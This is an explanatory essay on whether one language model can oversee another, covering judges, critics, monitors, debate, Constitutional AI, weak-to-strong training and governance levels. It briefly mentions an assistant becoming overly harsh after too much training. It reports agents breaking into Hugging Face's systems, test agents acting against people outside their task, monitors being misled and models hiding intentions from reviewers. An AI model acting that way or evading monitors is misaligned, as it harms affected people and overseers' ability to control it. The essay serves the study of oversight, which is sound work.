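# Whether one language model can oversee another, and what system-level governance requires

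## What it means for one model to oversee another

In AI oversight by AI, one language model, called the overseer model, examines another's outputs, actions or reasoning and reports what looks wrong. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

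It is now typical to use one of the most capable models to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the models that developers use inside their own companies. Developers often build those monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may be closely related to the model it oversees.

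This raises the questions of whether this kind of checking is good enough and what else needs rules besides the model: the software around it, the people who use it, or the company responsible for it.

### Models, agents and systems

A plain language model takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own. An agent asked to repair a fault in a web shop will open the source files, change a few lines, run the shop's tests, read the error message and try again, perhaps a hundred times. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that current systems can also browse the internet and work with other agents. The transcript records the agent's actions, the results its tools sent back and, where available, its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

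The agent in the web shop is more than a model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In the web shop, the other components include the tools, the permissions that determine which files and accounts the tools can reach, any memory carried over between tasks, and perhaps a second model that reviews the code. Oversight also has to account for the people who wrote the agent's instructions and those responsible for approving its changes.

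Lawmakers and standards bodies have not settled where the model ends and the system begins. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and found the boundary between them often ambiguous. Yet that boundary can decide who answers for a fault. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, it blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added around the model had drawn out the material. In Italy, by contrast, the problem may have been inside the model. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI, its developer, had added disclosures, which could not affect any personal data already in the model.

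### Judge, critic and monitor

Overseer models come in three roles, and the web shop could use them all. Suppose its owner has an agent writing new checkout code.

- A judge gives a score or verdict on an output. It compares two versions of the checkout code and rates the second 8 out of 10.
- A critic points out faults and leaves the verdict to someone else. It notes that the second version charges customers twice if they press the button twice, and a programmer decides what to do about that.
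- A monitor reads an agent's actions or reasoning during use and flags or blocks what looks wrong. The checkout agent opens a file of staff passwords, which its task gives it no reason to touch, and the monitor stops the step and alerts a person.

Developers began using models as judges because human evaluators are few and expensive, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). These judges are now a standard part of the pipelines that evaluate and improve models, but they have become less dependable as the work they assess has grown from single replies into long, specialised tasks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys one response, which is to make the judge an agent too. Another is to have a further model assess the judge's verdicts. That may well catch some errors, but it leaves open whether the further model is itself reliable.

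Monitors vary in what they review and when. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. A real-time monitor can intercept an action before it takes effect, while an offline monitor reviews transcripts afterward. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), describes how AI companies use offline monitoring. The monitor flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers examine it and decide whether it is a concern and how to respond.

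A company can layer several kinds of checks. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the bottom layer is a set of activation probes, which check the numbers inside a model for warning signs as it runs. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation sit above the probes, and people respond to the results. The probes are not overseer models in the sense used above, because they do not read and weigh a transcript as a language model does.

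### When the checking happens

Oversight can begin during training, when one model acts as a judge and scores many of another model's attempts at a task. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The judge's errors are unusually serious at this stage, because the model being trained learns whatever the judge rewards by mistake.

Before release, evaluators test the finished model and can use judges to grade its answers. Some tests are fixed sets of questions or scenarios. Others deliberately stress the model to bring out bad behaviour; OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists these under adversarial auditing. During use, monitors watch the model's behaviour. After an incident, investigators review the transcripts to establish what the agent did and why, often with a model to help them search.

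According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, safety increasingly depends on oversight through auditing, monitoring and investigation. The same overseer can do several of these tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models as monitors in training, evaluation and deployment.

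An overseer in this sense has the fairly modest task of detecting behaviour that nobody wanted. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in roughly those terms and distinguishes it from scalable oversight, the attempt to let a weaker supervisor, human or machine, check a more capable model. Scalable oversight has to be robust enough to train systems that surpass people, so a monitor that reliably catches a careless agent today is only weak evidence that scalable oversight will work.

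### Why people hand the checking to a model

The simplest reason to have a model do the overseeing is the volume of material. In 2026 the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), citing METR, reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site. One person reading eight hours a day would have had a little over two minutes for each transcript from this single incident.

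To stop a harmful action before it happens, a check also has to keep up with the agent, which can take its next step within seconds. A person who has to approve every step either slows the agent to human speed, which removes much of the reason to use it, or starts approving steps without looking.

Another reason to use a model as the overseer is that models now do work in mathematics and software security that few people can follow, and a reviewer who cannot follow the work can say little about whether it is right. A small, cheap overseer would be enough if volume and speed were the only concerns, but checking expert work calls for one nearly as capable as the model it checks, which costs more and may itself need oversight.

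### How to measure an overseer

Suppose a monitor goes through 1,000 transcripts. Twenty of them contain something bad, and the monitor flags 15 of those. It also flags 49 of the 980 good ones. Three fractions describe the situation:

- The catch rate is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags: bad cases flagged / all bad cases = 15/20, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the overseer wrongly flags: good cases flagged / all good cases = 49/980, or 5%.
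- The base rate is how common bad cases are among everything checked: all bad cases / all cases = 20/1,000, or 2%.

The base rate is a property of the traffic, not of the overseer, but it strongly affects how many of the alarms that reach a person are real.

A judge's catch rate depends on the cases it is measured on. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) treats the rate as varying across the work a judge covers, because language-model judges have known biases. The order of the answers sways them, and they tend to favour longer answers and their own. A judge with a good average catch rate can therefore still be lenient on the cases where leniency does harm.

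Measuring the catch rate also requires cases already known to be bad, and nobody has a complete list of the real ones. GovAI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore test whether their monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model (one whose aims depart from its developer's) might take. The result depends on how closely these attacks resemble real ones and on where in the process one counts catches. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks but not how many reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

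### Adequate for which job?

Whether a 75% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate are adequate depends on what the overseer is for. Suppose the developer only wants to know how common a fault is. The flagged transcripts are a mixture of real catches and false alarms:

share flagged = catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)

Rearranged, this becomes:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

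The monitor in the example flagged 64 of 1,000 transcripts, or 6.4%. Because its error rates are known, the developer can correct for them and estimate the share of bad cases as (6.4 − 5) / (75 − 5), or 2%. This is the correct share, even though the monitor missed a quarter of the bad cases. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The method needs error rates that hold for the traffic in question, and chance will make the estimate less precise in a small sample.

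When the job is to stop every instance of bad behavior, adjusting an estimate for the cases a monitor missed doesn't help. The monitor missed five bad transcripts, and if one of them records the deletion of a customer database, an accurate estimate of the base rate is little comfort. Prevention also requires catching an action before it is completed. Even an offline monitor that caught everything would do so too late to prevent what it caught, though it would let people limit the damage and prevent a repeat.

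How many misses are tolerable depends mostly on the agent being overseen and its task. UK AISI points out that the potential harm grows with the agent's access and the stakes of the task. A monitor that misses a quarter of bad actions may be good enough for an agent that can only draft text, but far too unreliable for one that can move money.

### What there is to govern: model, system, organisation

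Rules can therefore apply at more than one level. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term model-level governance for measures that respond to what a model can do. Examples are tests for dangerous capabilities before release, protection of the model's parameters against theft, and training that removes harmful knowledge or shapes behaviour. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so safety efforts came to focus mainly on those companies.

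System-level governance covers the tools, permissions, other models, people and procedures that a model works with. Goemans and colleagues use "system governance" more narrowly, for the products that others build on top of a model. They use "agent governance" for limits on agents' access, agent identity tags and rules for communication between agents. Both act on what surrounds the model. UK AISI had to make changes of this sort to its own testing in 2026, after agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people outside their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests.

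Entity governance applies to the organisation that builds or uses AI. It covers duties, structure, incentives and accountability, through measures such as reporting channels and safety committees. Stricter versions require the organisation to register or obtain authorisation. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for example, is a voluntary procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which the company's models misbehave. A company can adopt such a procedure without changing any model or permission.

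In the example of the deleted customer database, the developer could act at the model level by training the agent to ask before it deletes anything and testing whether it does. A system-level fix would withdraw the permission to delete, or require a person's approval for each deletion. At the organisational level, a rule could make a named manager answerable for granting that permission and require the company to report the loss. An overseer model is part of the system, and the organisation determines whether anyone acts on its alarms. Developers already mix the levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), alignment tests, monitoring and incident response in a single plan.

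### Two separate disputes

Some people argue that one language model can oversee another, because finding a fault is often easier than avoiding one, and critic models and debates between models can make finding faults easier still. Others argue that nobody should rely on a model overseer alone, since it may miss rare but serious cases or share the weaknesses of the model it checks.

The other dispute is about what the rules should apply to. Some would mainly govern the model, because dangerous capabilities originate there and there are few developers to supervise. Others would mainly govern the system and the organisation, because the same model can be harmless in one arrangement and dangerous in another.

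A position in one dispute does not commit anyone to a position in the other. Someone who trusts overseer models may still want strict duties on companies, if only to ensure that they keep the overseers running. A person who distrusts overseer models may conclude that a model has to be safe before deployment, or that no agent should have broad permissions. Many people also combine views within a single dispute. Goemans and colleagues want governance of systems and organisations to complement model-level measures, not replace them. UK AISI considers that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on conditions that are likely to erode.

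## The case that models can oversee models

People who think one language model can oversee another usually start from the fact that checking work often takes less time and skill than producing it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. If code, proofs and research are similar, a supervisor can check work it could not have done itself, and can check even harder work with a model's help.

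### Why checking should be easier than producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the argument in a 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike hoped that models would eventually do much of the research on making AI systems behave as people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating the results. That plan works only if evaluating research is easier than doing it.

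In the essay's everyday examples, football spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. Academic peer review is a harder case. Leike estimates that a paper for the AI conference NeurIPS takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), and committees can also agree on a mistake. Still, 12 hours of reading does seem to reveal something about 1,000 hours of work.

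Producing an answer can take longer than checking one. Someone who has forgotten the code of a four-digit padlock may have to try 10,000 combinations, but testing any one of them takes a second. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the general point that anyone with a checker can produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the extra work in producing an answer is the search.

Computer scientists describe this with two classes of problem. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, but nobody has proved it.

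Much of what language models write cannot be checked exactly. A judge of essays or business plans gives an approximate verdict, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that choosing outputs by such verdicts raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any of them is correct. For some tasks, checking is no easier than doing the task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

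Leike cautions that a reviewer who suspects a program contains a hidden trap cannot safely run it to see what happens, and that rewriting the program from scratch may be easier than finding the trap. Work designed to fool the checker is harder to check than ordinary work, and catching such work is one reason for having an overseer.

But people can often make checking easier by preparing for it, and Wei gives test cases as an example. The owner of the web shop could take a week to write thorough tests for the checkout code and then check any number of versions in minutes. The defensible claim is therefore that checking is easier than solving for many important tasks, and that people can make this true of more tasks. The evidence is mixed on whether the claim holds when language models do both jobs. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that they were often less accurate at verifying answers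 than at solving the same tasks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found an advantage for checking on factual questions, but only at a certain level of exposure to the facts in training.

### Critics: from summaries to CriticGPT

The most direct way to use the argument is to train a critic. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Paid labellers wrote critiques of model-written summaries of short texts, and the researchers trained a model to imitate those critiques. In one example, the critique was that the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when the setting was a video game.

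The researchers then asked labellers to find as many faults as they could in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. Labellers with help found about 50% more. They might just have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also used summaries that other labellers had written to mislead, each with a deliberate flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, which is still less than half. The share of their critiques that were valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), so the extra faults were mostly real.

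Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at saying what the flaw was, and the gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A critic may therefore have information about a flaw that it does not pass on to the person it is supposed to help.

OpenAI's next critic worked on code. By then the company was training ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. The method depends on raters who notice mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family, CriticGPT, to help them. Most of its training data came from bugs that people had put in on purpose:

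1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and edited it to introduce a subtle bug. In one case the original function created several separate lists. The altered version created several references to a single list, so that a change to one would change them all.
2. The contractor described the bug as if reporting it in a code review, and tested it on an existing critic. The bug was supposed to escape the critic at least once in three attempts. If it was too easy to spot, the contractor made it harder.
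3. The contractor ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside the contractor's own description, rating whether each caught the bug, whether it invented problems and how useful it was.
4. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Knowing about a bug in advance gives the rater something definite to look for. Without that knowledge, a rater struggles to judge an obscure complaint and may not notice what a critique has left out. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

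The critic's main weakness was inventing bugs. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward-model score + length modifier × number of passages criticised

A larger modifier favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Whoever runs the critic can therefore adjust this trade-off without retraining it, though the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

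For comparison, contractors wrote critiques without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the contractors invented far fewer problems than CriticGPT did. Contractors working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the critic alone, and they invented fewer problems than it did but more than contractors working without it.

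The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but it suggests that raters were passing many faulty answers.

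CriticGPT is now several generations old, and it read only short pieces of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unsuitable for practical deployment. OpenAI's later reviewer can read a project's whole code base and run programs. It checks every proposed code change inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside it.

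Trębacz and colleagues chose to let this reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth showing if the following is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug would lose an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 lost minutes. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. At a 20% chance it is worth 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should not make it. If a missed bug could empty customers' accounts, however, even that comment could be worth making. During training, when no programmer has to read the comments, OpenAI prefers a checker that catches as much as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

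This later work also offers fairly direct evidence for the verification argument. The reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the compute used by the model that wrote the code. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not count those that everyone had missed. As its compute was reduced, the reviewer also lost accuracy faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

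A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which would make it unreliable on new cases. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other fields, with the errors marked by experts. It scores models separately on whether they call a solution flawed and whether they find the flaw that the experts found.

### Debate: letting another model answer the critic

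A critique may itself be wrong, and the person reading it may be unable to tell. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving a second model the chance to reply. In the simplest version there are two models, which they call Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
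4. The judge reads the debate and picks as winner whichever model said the most that was true and useful.

The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss, and each can improve its chances of winning by exposing the other's mistakes. A developer would train a model by having it debate copies of itself many times. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

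The whole argument depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the story consistent with every fact the judge could check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In the paper's informal example, one player truthfully says that a hidden picture shows a cat and points to its green eye. The other player, who has to pretend that the picture shows a dog, says the green patch is grass. The first player then points out that grass would continue above or below the patch. Each new lie commits the liar to further claims, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the judge can look at.

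This narrowing lets a weak judge settle a dispute about a long answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate it by counting prime numbers. In a small case, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must split any disputed range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then chooses which half to dispute.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
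|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime, and since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. Alice could not have avoided this by splitting differently, because if the total is wrong and the two halves add up to it, at least one half must also be wrong. If Alice had told the truth, every split would have been correct, and Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number. The judge adds a few small numbers and tests one for primality. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds, but the judge would still test only one number.

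The theory behind debate extends the comparison with P and NP. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, and let q be a yes-or-no question.

- If the judge answers alone, it computes H(q), and it can settle the problems in P.
- If a model may present evidence x, the answer is yes when there is some x for which H(q, x) accepts. This covers NP.
- If an opponent may reply with y, the answer is yes when there is some x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. This covers a class that computer scientists believe to be larger than NP.
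- If the two alternate for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The last result is a theorem, but it assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies its rule without error. In a large version of the prime example, Bob would need to count the primes in each half to know which of Alice's figures was false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption of unlimited computing power with protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer still has the better expected payoff when its computing time is limited.

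Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies, and they list reasons why debate might fail with real judges. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Some conclusions depend on many pieces of weak evidence, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. A liar describing a random process can also choose a plausible outcome at every step and reach a wildly improbable result without any single step looking false. In their own toy experiment, debate raised the accuracy of an image classifier given six pixels of a handwritten digit from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later experiments with language models are a better guide to whether the central claim holds in practice.

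### AI feedback in place of human labels

Critics and debate, at least in their original form, leave the verdict with a person, while Constitutional AI gives many of the verdicts to a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed the method at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels marking harmful answers. People instead wrote 16 short principles for each of the method's two phases. Under one principle, the model judges which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

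In the first phase, a model critiques its own answers. The researchers took a model they had trained to be helpful but not harmless, and gave it requests meant to provoke bad answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then asked it what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the break-in. They repeated the critique and revision up to four times with randomly chosen principles, then trained a fresh model on the revised answers. The critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but the revisions were generally less harmful.

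The second phase uses a model as a judge. The model from the first phase writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model reads both answers and a randomly chosen principle, then gives the probability that each answer is the better one. The label records that probability, such as 0.8, instead of just a win, so it preserves how close the call was. The researchers combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

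Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its refusals, where the earlier assistants had often just declined to answer. The comparison was not quite even, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that were not evasive, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasiveness. The experiment still shows that a model's labels can replace a large number of human ones. This also makes the process easier to govern, because people can read and argue about 16 principles but not tens of thousands of separate ratings.

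With this method, too, the model learned its judge's mistakes. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its answers to hostile prompts, telling people they were valued and cared for. Bai and colleagues say that using AI supervision on more capable systems requires the supervisor's abilities to grow in proportion to those of the model it supervises, and the supervisor to remain aligned with what people intend.

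### Weak supervisors and strong students

The first of those conditions may be stricter than necessary. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weak model's labels could be good enough to train a much stronger one. They were hopeful because a strong model has already learned a great deal from its original training, though it might also learn to copy its supervisor's errors. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. Labels with many mistakes might then be enough to indicate that this is what they measure, and the supervisor would not have to teach the model to recognise good code.

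They tested the idea in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the large model gets from its supervisor's level towards its own best level:

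PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

Suppose the models have to classify changes to the web shop's code as safe or unsafe. The weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong ceiling, the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, is 90%. A strong model that learns from the weak labels and reaches 78% has a PGR of (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean it did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 would mean it matched the strong ceiling. PGR does not measure how serious the remaining mistakes are. In this example the strong model is still wrong about 22% of the changes, more than twice the 10% error rate at the ceiling.

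When Burns and colleagues used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, they typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Results were much poorer on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looking for better methods raised the share of the gap recovered (PGR) from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 on a pair of small models, but their best method brought no significant gain on a production model.

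### When the alternative is that nobody reads

The remaining argument is practical. A model overseer only has to be better than what would happen without it, which in many workplaces is very little checking.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox by default and asks the user before doing anything outside it. In practice, this human check did not stop much. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users responded to the interruptions by switching the restrictions off entirely. A sizeable minority inside OpenAI had told the system to allow every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Others approved commands they did not understand.

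The company responded by having a separate agent review these requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed in four of those seven, which left three questions for a person. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent oversteps its task, for instance by deleting something irreversibly. People trying to mislead the reviewer sometimes succeeded, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

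Having people read transcripts afterwards is even less practical. OpenAI's internal monitor went through tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. At two minutes each, ten million transcripts would keep more than 400 people reading full time for those five months. Few companies would hire that many, and most of the readers would spend months without seeing anything wrong. People could instead read a random sample, which would help to estimate how common a fault is but would miss most of the rare cases.

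A reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten is worse than a careful expert who reads every line, but better than a tired user who clicks "approve". This comparison assumes that adding the overseer changes nothing else. In their earlier work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Companies may also give agents more freedom because a model is watching them. If the web shop's owner lets an agent work overnight with access to customer accounts only because there is a monitor, then without the monitor the agent would not have been running, and there would have been no transcript to leave unread.

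## The case against relying on an overseer model

Critics of relying on an overseer model usually accept that it catches many problems. They ask who checks the overseer, and they worry that it misses the same cases as the other safeguards, that only people can find out how much it misses, and that a model trained against it will learn to evade it.

### Shared faults

Safety engineers rarely expect any one safeguard to be perfect, so they use several. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, they fail one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard would.

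Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. For two checks with miss rates m₁ and m₂:

chance that both miss = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Two checks that each miss 10% of bad cases will both miss 1% of them if their misses are independent. The correlation between their misses is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of bad cases. The first term is the rate for independent checks, and the second is the added effect of the correlation.

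The formula also applies to an agent and its overseer. Suppose each misunderstands 10% of the web shop's tasks, and the overseer catches the agent's mistake unless it misunderstands the same task. If their misunderstandings are uncorrelated, 1% of tasks end in an uncaught mistake, so the overseer catches 90% of mistakes. At a correlation of 0.5, uncaught mistakes rise to 5.5% of tasks and the catch rate falls to 45%, even though the overseer still misunderstands only 10% of tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which models build, defend and test the same software, and warns of defects that no stage is well placed to detect.

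The usual reply is to take the overseer from a different model family, trained separately by another developer. This should lower the correlation but may not remove it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and each of two checks misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each check misses 82% of them. Each check then misses 10% of cases overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%, of all cases.

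A different kind of check may therefore be more useful than another good model. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour safeguards with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail when the others do. If one model misses 10% of bad cases, adding a second with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses leaves 5.5% uncaught. A crude rule that misses 30%, but independently of the first model, would leave 3%.

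The arithmetic is undisputed, so the strength of this objection depends on how strongly real models' errors correlate. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches almost half of the errors that the first one misses, and it is useless only if it catches none of them.

### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Correcting an estimate for a judge's mistakes requires the judge's error rates. Finding those rates takes trusted labels, which are verdicts from experts or some other source that the developer treats as correct. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on how many trusted labels a judge can save. They assume that:

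- each answer is either right or wrong, and the developer wants to estimate b, the share of the model's answers that are right
- the developer has trusted labels for a random sample of answers and can get any number of judge verdicts
- its estimate has to be correct on average, and it uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions
- the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right (0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b)

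Under these conditions, no method of correcting the judge can more than halve the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision.

The standard correction takes the judge's average verdict on a large sample, then adds the average difference between trusted label and verdict on a small one. Verdicts are cheap, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample. With the best weighting and unlimited verdicts:

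trusted labels needed = (1 − ρ²) × trusted labels needed without a judge

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues show that no other method does better under their assumptions, and that ρ² cannot exceed one half.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and the judge is also right 90% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and makes all its mistakes on right ones. Half of its 200 rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the developer still needs 56% of the labels. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, ρ² is only 0.20 and the developer needs 80%. The judge has to detect the model's mistakes, but it makes at least as many itself, which makes its verdicts less informative. In general, ρ² is at most 1 − 1/(2b), where b is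 the model's accuracy, so it stays below one half however good both models are, even if each is right 99% of the time.

Without trusted labels, a judge can rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets those 85 right plus another ten. If the judge grades both models against its own answers, A scores 95 and B scores 85.

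Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The savings exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. The models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

A judge that makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated model could save up to 90% of the human labels, so the savings depend heavily on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. A developer can also use the judge to choose which cases people label instead of sampling at random. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with automatic scores to organise a simple human sample. But when Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU by subject, the judge rarely saved more than half the labels within a subject.

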